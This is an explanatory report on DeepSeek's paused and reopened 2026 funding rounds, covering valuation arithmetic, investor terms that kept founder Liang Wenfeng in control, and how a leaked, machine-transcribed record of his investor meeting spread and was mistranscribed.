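# DeepSeek's paused funding round of July 2026 and the leaked remarks of its founder, Liang Wenfeng

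## DeepSeek, its founder and how a private funding round works

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. In late July 2026 a transcript spread across the Chinese internet in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears to tell investors how heavily the company relies on chips from the American firm Nvidia and how far China lags behind the United States in AI. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript. On 25 July, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang. DeepSeek had reopened talks by 5 August, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). In October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had completed the round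 at $15 billion, nearly double its initial target. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) also gives the $15 billion figure.

DeepSeek first sold shares to outsiders in a funding round that opened in April 2026 and raised about 50 billion yuan. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) gives that sum as $7.4 billion, which implies a rate of about 6.75 yuan to the dollar. The conversions below use this mid-2026 rate.

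### Origins and ownership

Liang, born in 1985, holds two engineering degrees from Zhejiang University and co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015, according to Tech Buzz China (2026). High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, so it trades using mathematical models rather than analysts' judgement. By 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan.

The fund was buying AI chips years before it had a language model to train. Liang told Yu (于) (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that it went from a single graphics card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and eventually 10,000. Its second supercomputer, Firefly II, cost 1 billion yuan and ran on about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Yu cites a Chinese business outlet's count that no more than five companies in China had more than 10,000 graphics processors in 2023. Apart from the fund, the ones Yu mentions were large technology corporations. Liang attributed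 the purchases to curiosity about what AI could do, and said a few cards would have been enough for trading alone.

High-Flyer announced its move into large AI models in April 2023 and named the new company DeepSeek in May. The stated aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the whole range of human intellectual work. Liu writes in *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* that DeepSeek was funded by its parent's profits, while The Information (2026) reports that the money came from Liang's personal wealth. Liang controls High-Flyer, so the two accounts differ little.

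Accounts of who owned DeepSeek also differ. Fan and Li call High-Flyer the owner. Liu reports that until April 2026 the company register showed Liang holding 1% in his own name and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en holding the other 99%. Crossing the River's *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*, a translated summary of a Chinese article, identifies that partnership as one of Liang's affiliated entities, and Dataconomy's *Why DeepSeek’s CEO is turning down millions in funding* (2025) put his total holding at 84%. On any of these accounts, Liang could decide whether DeepSeek took outside money, from whom, and when to stop.

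### A founder who rarely speaks

Liang rarely speaks in public. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile from early 2025, counts two media interviews with him, one in 2023 and one in 2024, both with the Chinese outlet Waves. He gave no interviews and made no public comments in the month after DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). Digital Today, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in April 2026 that he had seldom appeared in public since a televised meeting with President Xi Jinping in February 2025, and that a senior researcher had become the company's public face. A transcript that purports to record him talking to investors for four hours was therefore bound to attract readers.

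The breakthrough was R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. It matched o1, then OpenAI's reasoning model, in mathematics, coding and reasoning. *Crossing the River* gives its disclosed training cost as $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model from which it started. These sums cover the training runs but not salaries, earlier experiments or chips, so they are a poor guide to the cost of building such a company from nothing. Even so, American competitors were spending far more. Investors who had assumed that better AI would always need more Nvidia hardware sold the stock, and Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value, which Campbell (2025), in *Liang Wenfeng*, calls the largest fall for a single company in US stock-market history.

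R1 also became a political symbol, because Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* credits R1 and its predecessor V3 with challenging assumptions about whether China could compete under those restrictions. The journal Nature named Liang one of ten people who shaped science in 2025. *Deepseek founder, 'deep diver' in Nature's 2025 list of science influencers* (Li, 2025) reports that Nature chose him on the grounds that R1 had shown the American lead to be smaller than many experts thought.

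Liang himself was less optimistic when Yu interviewed him again in July 2024, six months before R1. Asked about plans to raise money, he said the problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to the design and training of the models and another factor of two to how efficiently they learned from data. The remarks that caused a stir in 2026 therefore had a precedent in print, although far fewer people were paying attention in 2024.

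### "No fundraising, no IPO, and no commercialization"

TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) lists these as the principles DeepSeek followed before 2026. Crossing the River calls them Liang's "three iron rules" and quotes him in support, without naming a source for the quotation. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.

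Liang's statements on record are milder. In 2023 he told Yu that he was talking to possible funders, and that venture capital firms were a poor fit because they needed to sell their stakes eventually and wanted products on the market soon. In 2024 he said only that DeepSeek had no financing plan in the short term. The company also charged other businesses for access to its models, at a price Liang described as slightly above cost, and Yu reported in 2024 that it was already profitable.

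The slogan is a better guide to his conduct. Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment — for now*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Liang turned away would-be investors, including Tencent and Alibaba, in March 2025, when R1 was at the height of its fame. He was reportedly wary of money that might change the company's practice of giving its models away. The leaked transcript, which circulated in Chinese as *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"), opens on the same theme. Liang tells investors that the first few dozen employees never thought about a stock-market listing. If the transcript is genuine, he said this to investors from whom he was about to accept billions of yuan.

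### How a private round proceeds

In a private funding round, a company issues new shares and sells them to investors it chooses, outside a stock exchange. The round begins with talks in which the company shows selected investors its plans and some of its accounts, usually under a promise of confidentiality. The two sides also negotiate the share price and terms such as voting rights, access to information and how soon investors may sell.

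If the company and the investors agree, they normally write the main terms in a short document called a term sheet. Most of a term sheet is not binding. It settles the outline of the deal before the investors pay lawyers and accountants to examine the company and draft the full contracts. Once both sides sign those contracts, the investors must pay and the company must issue the shares, provided that any remaining conditions, such as an official approval, are met. Payment may follow within days or take months, and a large round can have several payment dates. A press report that a round has "closed" may therefore mean that the contracts are signed or that the money has arrived, and reporters do not always specify which.

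The last step is registration, when a Chinese company enters its shareholders and its registered capital, the nominal sum they have undertaken to contribute, in a public register. Commercial data services republish these entries. One for DeepSeek appeared in April 2026, just as the first round was getting under way. Liu reports that Liang had raised his own contribution from 100,000 yuan to 5.1 million and the company's registered capital from 10 million to 15 million, which lifted his direct stake from 1% to 34%. Digital Today notes that Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, so a 34% stake leaves all the other shareholders combined just short of that threshold. Registered capital has little to do with market value. Liang put in 5 million yuan, less than $1 million, when investors were reportedly discussing a valuation of more than $10 billion.

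DeepSeek gave its notice in July 2026, after agreement but before signature. According to Fan and Li, the company orally told some investors who had expected to sign in the coming days that they would not be doing so. Neither side is normally bound at this stage. Under China's Civil Code, parties who put their contract in a formal document have a contract once both have signed or sealed it; until then, the investor owes no money and the company owes no shares. An oral notice is enough because breaking off talks requires no particular form.

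A term sheet may still contain a few binding clauses, typically on confidentiality or a period in which the company may not negotiate with anyone else. A party that negotiates in bad faith or conceals something important can be liable for the other side's losses. A contract can also exist without signatures if one side has carried out its main obligation and the other has accepted it. Fan and Li mention none of these exceptions in DeepSeek's case. The prospective investors had presumably spent time and money on legal work, but they could invest elsewhere, and DeepSeek could return later with a different price or different investors.

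### What a valuation means

The pre-money valuation is the value that the company and its investors agree on before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation includes that money:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

investor's share = sum paid ÷ post-money valuation

Suppose a company and an investor agree on a pre-money valuation of 90 million yuan, and the investor pays in 10 million. The post-money valuation is 100 million, and the investor owns 10%. A year later the company raises another 50 million at a pre-money valuation of 150 million, for a post-money valuation of 200 million. The first investor's stake is worth 15 million both just before and just after the new money comes in, but it falls from 10% of the company to 7.5%. An early investor's gain is the change from the post-money valuation of the earlier round to the pre-money valuation of the later one,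 which here is a rise from 100 million to 150 million, or 50%. Comparing the two post-money valuations would wrongly suggest that the investment had doubled.

The formula can also be used backwards, to calculate a company's value from the price of a stake, and this produced the first solid figure for DeepSeek. In July 2026 the luggage maker Anhui Korrun told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. Dividing the payment by the stake gives a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, or about US$52 billion, as AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Subtracting the round's 50 billion yuan gives a pre-money valuation of about 300 billion yuan. Both valuations apply what a few investors paid for a small stake, on terms particular to them, to the whole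 company, so neither is a market price in the ordinary sense.

### Chips, software and models

Much of the new money was for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, using enormous quantities of text. The finished model also uses compute every time someone runs it. According to Yu, people in the industry commonly assumed in 2023 that training a large model from scratch required at least 10,000 A100 chips.

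Nvidia's A100 is an AI accelerator, a chip built to do many of an AI model's calculations at once. Most of these calculations are multiplications of large tables of numbers. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because the design began in computer graphics. Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese alternative.

Rival chipmakers have to compete with Nvidia's software as well as its hardware. AI engineers have spent well over a decade writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and its libraries of ready-made routines. To move to an Ascend chip, a company must adapt and retest that code, and often accept slower results until its engineers have tuned it. Liang told Yu in 2024 that Nvidia's chips in theory held no technical secrets, but that a competitor would need time to assemble a team and catch up with the next generation. He also said many Chinese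 chips failed to develop because they lacked a technical community around them.

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. The main rules date from October 2022, and the US government has revised them repeatedly. High-Flyer acquired its A100s before those rules, which gave DeepSeek a stock of hardware that a Chinese company starting later could not simply order.

DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone may download and run. Liang and the press usually say "open source", though strictly that would require more, such as enough information about the training data for others to rebuild the model. The company earns money mainly through its API, a paid interface that lets other companies' software send text to DeepSeek's models and receive answers. It charges by the token, a word or fragment of a word. In May 2024 its V2 model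 cost 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo by Yu's comparison, and the larger Chinese technology companies cut their own prices in response. Publishing the weights can reduce API income, since a customer with enough hardware can run the model without paying DeepSeek. Many business customers do this, according to Crossing the River.

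## Two funding rounds in three months, April to mid-July 2026

Sales of API access did not cover the cost of DeepSeek's research. The company lost 935 million yuan ($139 million) in 2025 on revenue of only about 50 million, according to figures from The Information in The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*. Liang covered the loss. With High-Flyer's backing, he could probably have carried losses of that size for years. He turned to outside investors in April 2026 for a reason other than running out of money, and the people who spoke to reporters disagreed about what it was.

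### Why Liang took outside money

Liang first sought at least $300 million at a valuation of at least $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026), a summary of The Information's report of 17 April. He would have sold about 3% of the company. Shortly afterwards, the Financial Times' *DeepSeek targets $20bn valuation to stop poaching of staff* put the sum in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and cited two people who saw no urgent need for cash. They said Liang mainly wanted to set a price for the shares, to reassure researchers who held stock options.

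A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. It is worth having only if the shares rise above that price, and DeepSeek's shares had no market price. An industry insider told Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors*, that the options' value depended entirely on the company's internal valuation. Until an outsider paid for shares, a researcher with a rival offer had to trust DeepSeek's number. This mattered because options typically make up a large part of an AI researcher's pay, and sometimes most of it. DeepSeek's cash salaries were competitive, one of the Financial Times' sources said, but rivals could point to a valuation. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, was valued at $18 billion, and the Hong Kong stock market valued MiniMax at $34 billion and Zhipu at $58 billion.

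Several researchers had already left DeepSeek. Guo Daya, a leading author of the R1 paper, joined TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Wang Bingxuan, a veteran of the model-training team, went to Tencent, the social media and games company. Liu Xiaojie also names Luo Fuli, who helped design V2 and left for Xiaomi, and Ruan Chong, who moved to a driving-software firm. The Chinese outlet LatePost estimated that Guo's pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his options, according to Bingyan Wang's *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (2026). The Financial Times' sources played down the departures, saying that only a small number of researchers had left. But the number of departures probably understates the damage, since Xiaomi has released models since Luo's arrival that beat DeepSeek's on a number of benchmarks, according to GMT Eight's *China’s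 DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026).

Liang could have priced the options without raising much money. The Financial Times reports that he considered a share buyback, or a formula based on the company's performance, in case he could not agree terms with investors. The need to price the options therefore explains the small sale in April much better than it explains the 50 billion yuan that DeepSeek ended up taking.

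The cost of compute is the more likely reason for the larger sum. By 6 May the plan had grown to $3 billion or $4 billion, for computing capacity and employee benefits, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round* (2026). An AI entrepreneur told Liu Xiaojie that Liang could not subsidise DeepSeek from High-Flyer indefinitely.

On 26 June, The Information reported a more specific trigger. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking said he changed his mind because of Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had released as a preview in April and said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The dates are consistent with this, since the first report of DeepSeek's talks came in the middle of that month. The figure of $300 million fits less well, because a founder alarmed by an American rival's lead would want billions of dollars' worth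 of chips. Liang may have planned a small sale to price the options and then enlarged it after seeing Mythos, which would reconcile the accounts, but no source has said so. The three people also gave their explanation after the round had closed and its outcome was known.

In the leaked transcript, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, Liang calls a stable team DeepSeek's greatest core interest, perhaps its only one. He tells investors that the round has greatly reduced the risk of losing people, because employees now hold valuable options. He says he would also gladly spend all the money on chips within six months, but doubts that he can because chips are scarce and expensive. Spending 20 billion yuan in 2026 would already be a superb result for his purchasing department, he says. If the transcript is accurate, the first round raised more than Liang expected to be able to spend on chips that year.

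### From $10 billion to more than $50 billion

On 22 April The Information reported that Tencent and the e-commerce company Alibaba were in talks to invest at a valuation of more than $20 billion, double the figure under discussion five days earlier. On 6 May the Financial Times put the valuation at about $45 billion, and Reuters, citing three sources, reported as much as $50 billion. Two days later The Information reported that DeepSeek hoped to raise up to 50 billion yuan and that Liang planned to be the largest investor. In three weeks the valuation had risen about fivefold and the amount sought more than twentyfold.

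The early valuations came from people describing the talks, and nobody bought shares at those prices. The opening figure of $10 billion was low. It would have made the most famous AI company in China worth little more than half as much as Moonshot and about a sixth as much as Zhipu, so bidders had room to go higher. The increase therefore reflects that low starting point at least as much as any change in DeepSeek's business between April and June.

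The round's closing date is less certain than most reports suggest, and early June, mid-June and mid-July are all defensible. Investors began signing term sheets in the first days of June, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Close to Sealing $7 Billion Funding in Historic AI Deal* (2026). The Information reported on 15 June that the round had closed. Reuters reported that Anhui Korrun, the luggage maker that disclosed its indirect stake, told the stock exchange that the investors in its fund had paid in full by 17 June and that the investment was complete on 15 July.

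### The investors

Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, two-fifths of the total. Tencent invested 10 billion and CATL, the world's largest maker of electric car batteries, 5 billion. The games company NetEase, the online retailer JD.com and the venture capital firm IDG Capital each invested 3 billion, and the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested 1 billion. These sums, which add up to 45 billion yuan, come from an article by the Chinese outlet Guiji Guancha Pro, translated in the China newsletter Sinocism (2026). A list by the business outlet 36Kr, carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur, adds 3 billion from the investment firm Monolith and 1.5 billion each from Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang. 36Kr's total is about 51 billion, so some reports use that number instead of 50 billion.

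Liang supplied 20 billion yuan himself, so DeepSeek raised only about 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) from other investors. In the spring, reporters had expected a state fund to lead the round. Jiang (2026) notes in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that by taking the largest part of the round, Liang ensured that he would keep control of the company.

*DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu Jing, 2026) gives the fullest account of how DeepSeek chose its investors, though much of it is hearsay, and Liu Jing presents it as such. DeepSeek reportedly kept a list of acceptable funds, set a minimum of 5 billion yuan, accepted only yuan-based funds and forbade investors to pass on parts of their allocation. One prominent investor is said to have dropped out because it had sold shares to backers in the Middle East. Sequoia China and Hillhouse, two of China's best-known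 investment firms, did not take part either. The most common explanation for Sequoia's absence was its foreign backers.

Very few Chinese venture funds can put even 3 billion yuan into a single deal. Several asked to split the sum among a number of vehicles, and DeepSeek lowered the minimum to 1.5 billion, which is exactly what Loyal Valley and Shixiang invested, according to 36Kr's list. The change also let in many more investors. Liu Jing traced the money behind the ten or so named investors and counted roughly 100 institutions and individuals, among them local governments, insurers, the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring and a distillery. Korrun, one of the smallest known backers, put 40 million yuan into a fund of 2.9 billion. Some of the backers were listed companies that had to disclose what they had bought, and their filings became the only official evidence of the price.

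### Five valuations for one round

Reports of the first round's valuation run from $50 billion to $67 billion.

| Figure reported | Value after the new money | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More than $50 billion | Not specified | Unnamed sources, The Information |
| 350.88 billion yuan | $52 billion | Korrun's filing, Reuters |
| 367.5 billion yuan before the new money ($54 billion) | 417.5 billion yuan, or $62 billion | Guiji Guancha Pro, no source given, Sinocism |
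| About 400 billion yuan | $59 billion | One unnamed source, Jiang |
| About 450 billion yuan | $67 billion | Two unnamed people, Reuters |

Some of the spread may come from confusion between pre-money and post-money valuations, since 350 billion yuan before the investment and 400 billion after it would describe the same deal. Reuters' *Chinese AI giant DeepSeek eyes $7.4 billion funding round* (2026) gave a post-money range of 350 to 400 billion yuan, which includes both figures. Every row of the table is consistent with "more than $50 billion".

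Confusion over labels cannot rescue all the figures, however. The pre-money valuation of 367.5 billion yuan is the one that Chinese reports of the transcript repeated, and it gives the following result:

367.5 billion + 50 billion = 417.5 billion yuan post-money

50 ÷ 417.5 = 12.0% of DeepSeek for everyone in the round, including Liang

30 ÷ 417.5 = 7.2% for the outsiders

At that price, the 2.9 billion yuan from Korrun's fund would have bought 0.69% of DeepSeek, but Korrun's filing puts the stake at 0.8265%. Another listed company, Jiuan Medical, disclosed that it had paid 750 million yuan for about 0.21%, which implies a valuation of about 357 billion yuan, close to the valuation in Korrun's filing. At the valuation in Korrun's filing, the whole round bought about 14% of the company, including about 8.5% for outside investors.

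The best-supported figure is 351 billion yuan, because two listed companies, which answer to a regulator for what they disclose, independently arrived at nearly the same price. Reuters cautions that the filings do not specify whether the funds bought new shares, existing shares or securities with different rights. Investors may therefore have paid different prices. The 450 billion yuan figure is the least likely of the five. Reuters published it on 15 July, a day before it reported Korrun's filing, and by September was describing the valuation simply as over $50 billion.

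Liang's stake comes to about 78% on either basis. If he held 84% before the round, as Dataconomy reported in 2025, the new shares would have reduced his holding to between 72% and 74%, and his 20 billion yuan investment would have added 5 or 6 points. TMTPost's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* cites the same estimate from Bloomberg. Fan and Li report that the round more than doubled his fortune on paper, from $16.7 billion to $36 billion by Bloomberg's count, and made him the richest founder of an AI model developer.

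### The terms that kept Liang in control

Almost all of the outside investors bought into DeepSeek through a limited partnership that Liang manages. As general partner, he makes its decisions and votes the DeepSeek shares that Tencent, CATL and the others paid for, while the investors, as limited partners, supply capital and share in the gains. They also accepted a five-year lock-up, during which they may not sell. The Information reported these terms on 15 June, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Reuters repeated them in *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* but could not immediately verify them. TMTPost writes that the investors got no board seats and that Liang insisted on checking who was behind each fund.

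In exchange, investors receive non-public financial information and a preferential right to take part in later rounds, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Liang was less open in the spring. In April, a person in the talks told the Financial Times that Liang was unwilling to share more than the bare minimum of financial figures. The person suggested that state funds with no performance targets might suit him best.

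The state AI fund was the only investor to invest directly rather than through the partnership. It has voting rights, which even Tencent lacks, and no lock-up. Its 1 billion yuan bought only 0.2% or 0.3% of the company, too little for its votes to decide anything, but the investment makes an arm of the state a direct shareholder.

Liang's 78% stake already lets him pass any resolution that requires two-thirds of the votes, and outsiders with 7% to 9% could not have blocked him even without these protections. The partnership will be more useful to him later. Each new round will shrink his stake, as would a stock-market listing, but he will keep the votes he exercises for the investors for as long as the partnership lasts. The partnership also spares him the pressure for early profits that he had associated with venture capital since 2023.

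Liang's most important demand concerned DeepSeek's staff. Liu Jing reports that he asked large corporations and venture funds alike not to recruit them or encourage them to start companies. GMT Eight describes the request as a condition of investing, set out at the online investor meeting in May, and adds that nobody has independently verified it. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* also calls it a condition and says it covered funding rival start-ups too. All three accounts may come from a single report.

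Such a promise would restrain Tencent, which had hired Wang Bingxuan before becoming the largest outside investor, but not ByteDance, which hired Guo, or Xiaomi, which hired Luo, since neither appears on any list of investors. To keep staff from leaving for those two companies, DeepSeek has only the options, which after June could be valued using the price outside investors had paid. DeepSeek reportedly also preferred investors with no stake in another large-model developer, but had to drop that preference because nearly every leading Chinese fund already had one. Monolith, for instance, was an early backer of Moonshot.

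### The second round opens

In mid-July, about a month after the first round was reported closed, DeepSeek was back in talks with investors. *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said that DeepSeek had limited the first round to a few selected backers and that others still wanted to invest. Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* reports, citing the business magazine Caijing, that there was a waiting list of investors. No report names them. A columnist for TMTPost guessed that DeepSeek also wanted more state funds among its shareholders before a listing, for which it had begun to prepare.

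DeepSeek also had new uses for money. On 25 June it announced that it would at least double the size of every department. Reuters reported in July that it was hiring engineers to design its own inference chip, which would run finished models rather than train new ones. TMTPost's columnist estimates that developing an advanced inference chip has a one-off cost of 3.5 to 7 billion yuan, and thinks DeepSeek's total spending on chips could pass 10 billion yuan, including mass production and data centres. If this outside estimate is right, a company with revenue in the hundreds of millions could quickly spend a round of several billion.

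The reported terms differ but may be consistent. Fan and Li write in Bloomberg that DeepSeek wanted at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion. Reuters reported as much as 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion, and The Information also put the round at 50 billion. The amounts are compatible because Bloomberg gave only a minimum, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek is preparing an IPO and chasing a $71bn valuation* notes that Bloomberg expected the final sum might be several times that. The valuations may agree too. Reuters did not specify whether its 500 billion included the new money, and a company worth 480 billion that raises 20 billion is worth 500 billion afterwards. Jiang's pre-money valuation of $70 billion is about 473 billion yuan, close to Bloomberg's.

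New investors would have received about 2% of DeepSeek for 10 billion yuan at the lower valuation, or about 9% for 50 billion yuan at the higher one, if the higher valuation excluded the new money. Liang would have kept a large majority of the shares in either case.

The new valuation of 480 billion yuan was 37% higher than June's if the first round valued DeepSeek at 351 billion, but only 15% higher if the earlier figure was 417.5 billion. The Next Web's "sevenfold repricing in three months" starts from April's $10 billion valuation, at which no one had invested. By the calculation from Korrun's own filing, the company had a paper gain of more than a third on the day its fund completed its investment, because Reuters reported the new valuation that same day. The five-year lock-up would prevent the fund from cashing in that gain.

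### 140 to 185 times revenue

The Information reported in July that DeepSeek's annualised revenue had recently reached between $400 million and $500 million, apparently almost all of it from the API. Annualised revenue is what a company would bring in over a full year if sales continued at their recent pace, often measured over a single month. Bloomberg's minimum valuation of 480 billion yuan (about $71 billion) is about 142 times the higher revenue figure, and Reuters' 500 billion yuan (about $74 billion) is about 185 times the lower one.

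Even these multiples are too low. In August The Information obtained DeepSeek's revenue for January to July, which was about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million). At an annualised rate of $400 million to $500 million, DeepSeek would take in 225 to 280 million yuan a month, so two months would bring in roughly as much as it earned in those seven. If both reports are right, sales rose very steeply just before the July talks, and the projection is based on a few good weeks. Extending the average for the seven months to a full year gives about 814 million yuan, which makes the price roughly 600 times revenue. That multiple is too high because it ignores the growth, so the true figure for a buyer in July lay between the two calculations.

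DeepSeek still lost 715 million yuan in the same seven months. The Standard reports that its API business had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, before research and other overheads) of 82.9%. The margin for the whole company was 44.6%. The free chatbot is a likely reason for the difference, since Liang describes its users in the transcript as a pure cost for now.

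Anthropic had revenue of $11.5 billion in the second quarter alone, more than 160 times what DeepSeek took in over seven months. Investors who accepted DeepSeek's price plainly had reasons other than present sales. They could compare it with Zhipu, which the stock market valued at $95 billion in June, according to Jiang, well above what DeepSeek was asking in July. They could also hope that revenue would keep multiplying. Liang told them in May, if the transcript is genuine, that several hundred million dollars a year was quite possible and that a billion would roughly cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. Even at a billion dollars a year, the price discussed in July would have been more than 70 times revenue.

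## How the transcript became public and how far it can be trusted

While DeepSeek was negotiating the second round in July, people in China's AI and investment circles were quoting remarks that Liang had made to investors in the first. Fragments had been going around for about a month, according to 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026). On the evening of 22 July, a 42-page PDF appeared that looked like a complete record of the remarks.

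### The meeting of 20 May

The date of the meeting comes from the PDF. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* ("This 42-page PDF really is very 'Liang Wenfeng'"), reports that the PDF dates the recording to 20 May and the compilation to 16 July, and that the audio file is named "deepseek 0520.m4a". Bloomberg Law, which 姚 cites, reported on 22 May that Liang had restated his commitment to open source and AGI in at least one meeting with investors. The date also fits the transcript, in which Liang puts DeepSeek's last model release at about the end of April and expects the next around the end of June.

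The investors listening to Liang had not yet signed term sheets and could still withdraw, so he had a strong reason to make DeepSeek's prospects sound good. His admissions of weakness are therefore more credible than his promises.

Some accounts place the meeting in Hangzhou, while GMT Eight and The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, say it was held online. The transcript supports the online version. The moderator tells Liang that his video has dropped out, Liang reads comments that investors have typed, and the moderator points him to the chat window of a Zoom call. Liang may well have joined from Hangzhou, in which case both accounts are right.

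The recording lasts about 3 hours and 44 minutes, which most reports round up to four hours. Liang spoke for the first two and a half hours and then took questions for about an hour, according to 李 and 温's (2026) National Business Daily article *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng's closed-door meeting of 3 hours 44 minutes cover?"). Before the questions began, the moderator said that Liang had shared sensitive information, and asked the investors not to record the screen or pass on figures, especially the number of chips.

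Somebody had a recording all the same, and it is not known who leaked it. 针尖's *腾讯“裁员”风波背后* (2026), an essay on leaks from closed meetings at Chinese technology companies, mentions the DeepSeek case and blames cheap AI recording devices. These cost a few hundred yuan and can record and summarise a meeting without using the company's network, which makes the leaker hard to trace. In DeepSeek's case, this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

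### From quotations to a full text

The Chinese outlet Elsewhere had reported on DeepSeek's fundraising in June, and the part of that report its readers discussed most was the four-hour investor meeting. At 23:33 on 22 July, it published 52 of Liang's remarks in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) ("What did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?"). The editors wrote that they had collected the remarks from several sources, that their material was limited and that some of the wording might differ from the original.

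This is the earliest version with a firm publication time, but the PDF reached readers the same evening. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), published at midday on 23 July, said the PDF had circulated in the industry the night before. It is impossible to tell which of the two came out first. If the compilation date is right, the PDF had already existed for six days.

Elsewhere may not have worked from the PDF. Most of its 52 remarks match the full text closely, but a few lines do not appear there. In one, Liang says DeepSeek does not want to make enemies, and in another he promises that the company will still run on a shared vision as it grows. Either Elsewhere had a second record of the meeting or its editors paraphrased freely.

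The remarks then spread within a day. 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a summary by the technology site IT Home, appeared at 9 a.m. on 23 July and credited Elsewhere. Guiji Guancha Pro, an account on NetEase's self-publishing platform, posted a lightly edited text the same day, and Sinocism translated its opening. 李 and 温 obtained the record, which was 34,000 Chinese characters long, and condensed it into ten themes and six exchanges with investors. Tencent's technology news desk arranged it into 118 remarks, and Yicai also reported on it.

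The published versions differed considerably in what they revealed. The selection in Elsewhere mentions neither Nvidia nor Huawei. The Low Down, which told its readers that parts of the transcript were sensitive, translated only 13 of the questions and answers. Others printed more of what the moderator had asked investors to keep private. 凤凰网科技, for example, included DeepSeek's stock of chips and its distance behind the United States in its opening summary. The full text was therefore more harmful to DeepSeek than the selections that focused on Liang's philosophy, which were fairly harmless.

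### Misheard words and wrong translations

In a note that 姚 reproduces, the PDF's compiler said that speech-recognition software had produced the text and that an AI had then arranged it without distinguishing the speakers. The compiler warned that names and numbers might be wrong and referred readers to the original recording. 姚 searched Chinese and foreign websites for that recording and found nothing, so the public has no way to check the text against it.

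Speech-recognition software must distinguish between Chinese words that sound alike, and it does worst with names. In one circulating full text, the first investor to ask a question addresses Liang as "Brother Yang". Elsewhere in that text, Liang appears to tell investors that DeepSeek cannot afford to "call" the largest models. 李 and 温 print "train", which makes sense, and put the character in quotation marks, apparently to mark their correction. They leave unchanged a phrase a few lines later, where Liang talks about training a model "as large as AI" and a company's name has presumably dropped out.

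Some corrections to the transcript attribute new wording to Liang. He says DeepSeek first priced one model high because it feared too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter, to cheers in the company's group chat. The PDF gives the model's name as "DDCP", which 姚 thinks is a recognition error. Elsewhere's version has "one of our models". 机构调研记 has "DeepSeek V4", which may be correct, but readers of that version would not know that an editor probably supplied the name.

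The Low Down's translation contains a more serious case. An investor asks about coding agents that could catch up with "MILES", and Liang replies that "Office" is a fairly certain target but "MIS" is not. In a note, the newsletter's editors say Miles is DeepSeek's own software for reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results. It is more likely that the transcription software misheard the names of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Opus. Later in the Chinese text, the first name appears as "MILOS", and an investor asks whether DeepSeek's next model will compare with "O4.7", which looks like a version of Opus. If so, Liang was telling investors which American models he expected to match, and the translation turned his answer into a remark about DeepSeek's internal tools.

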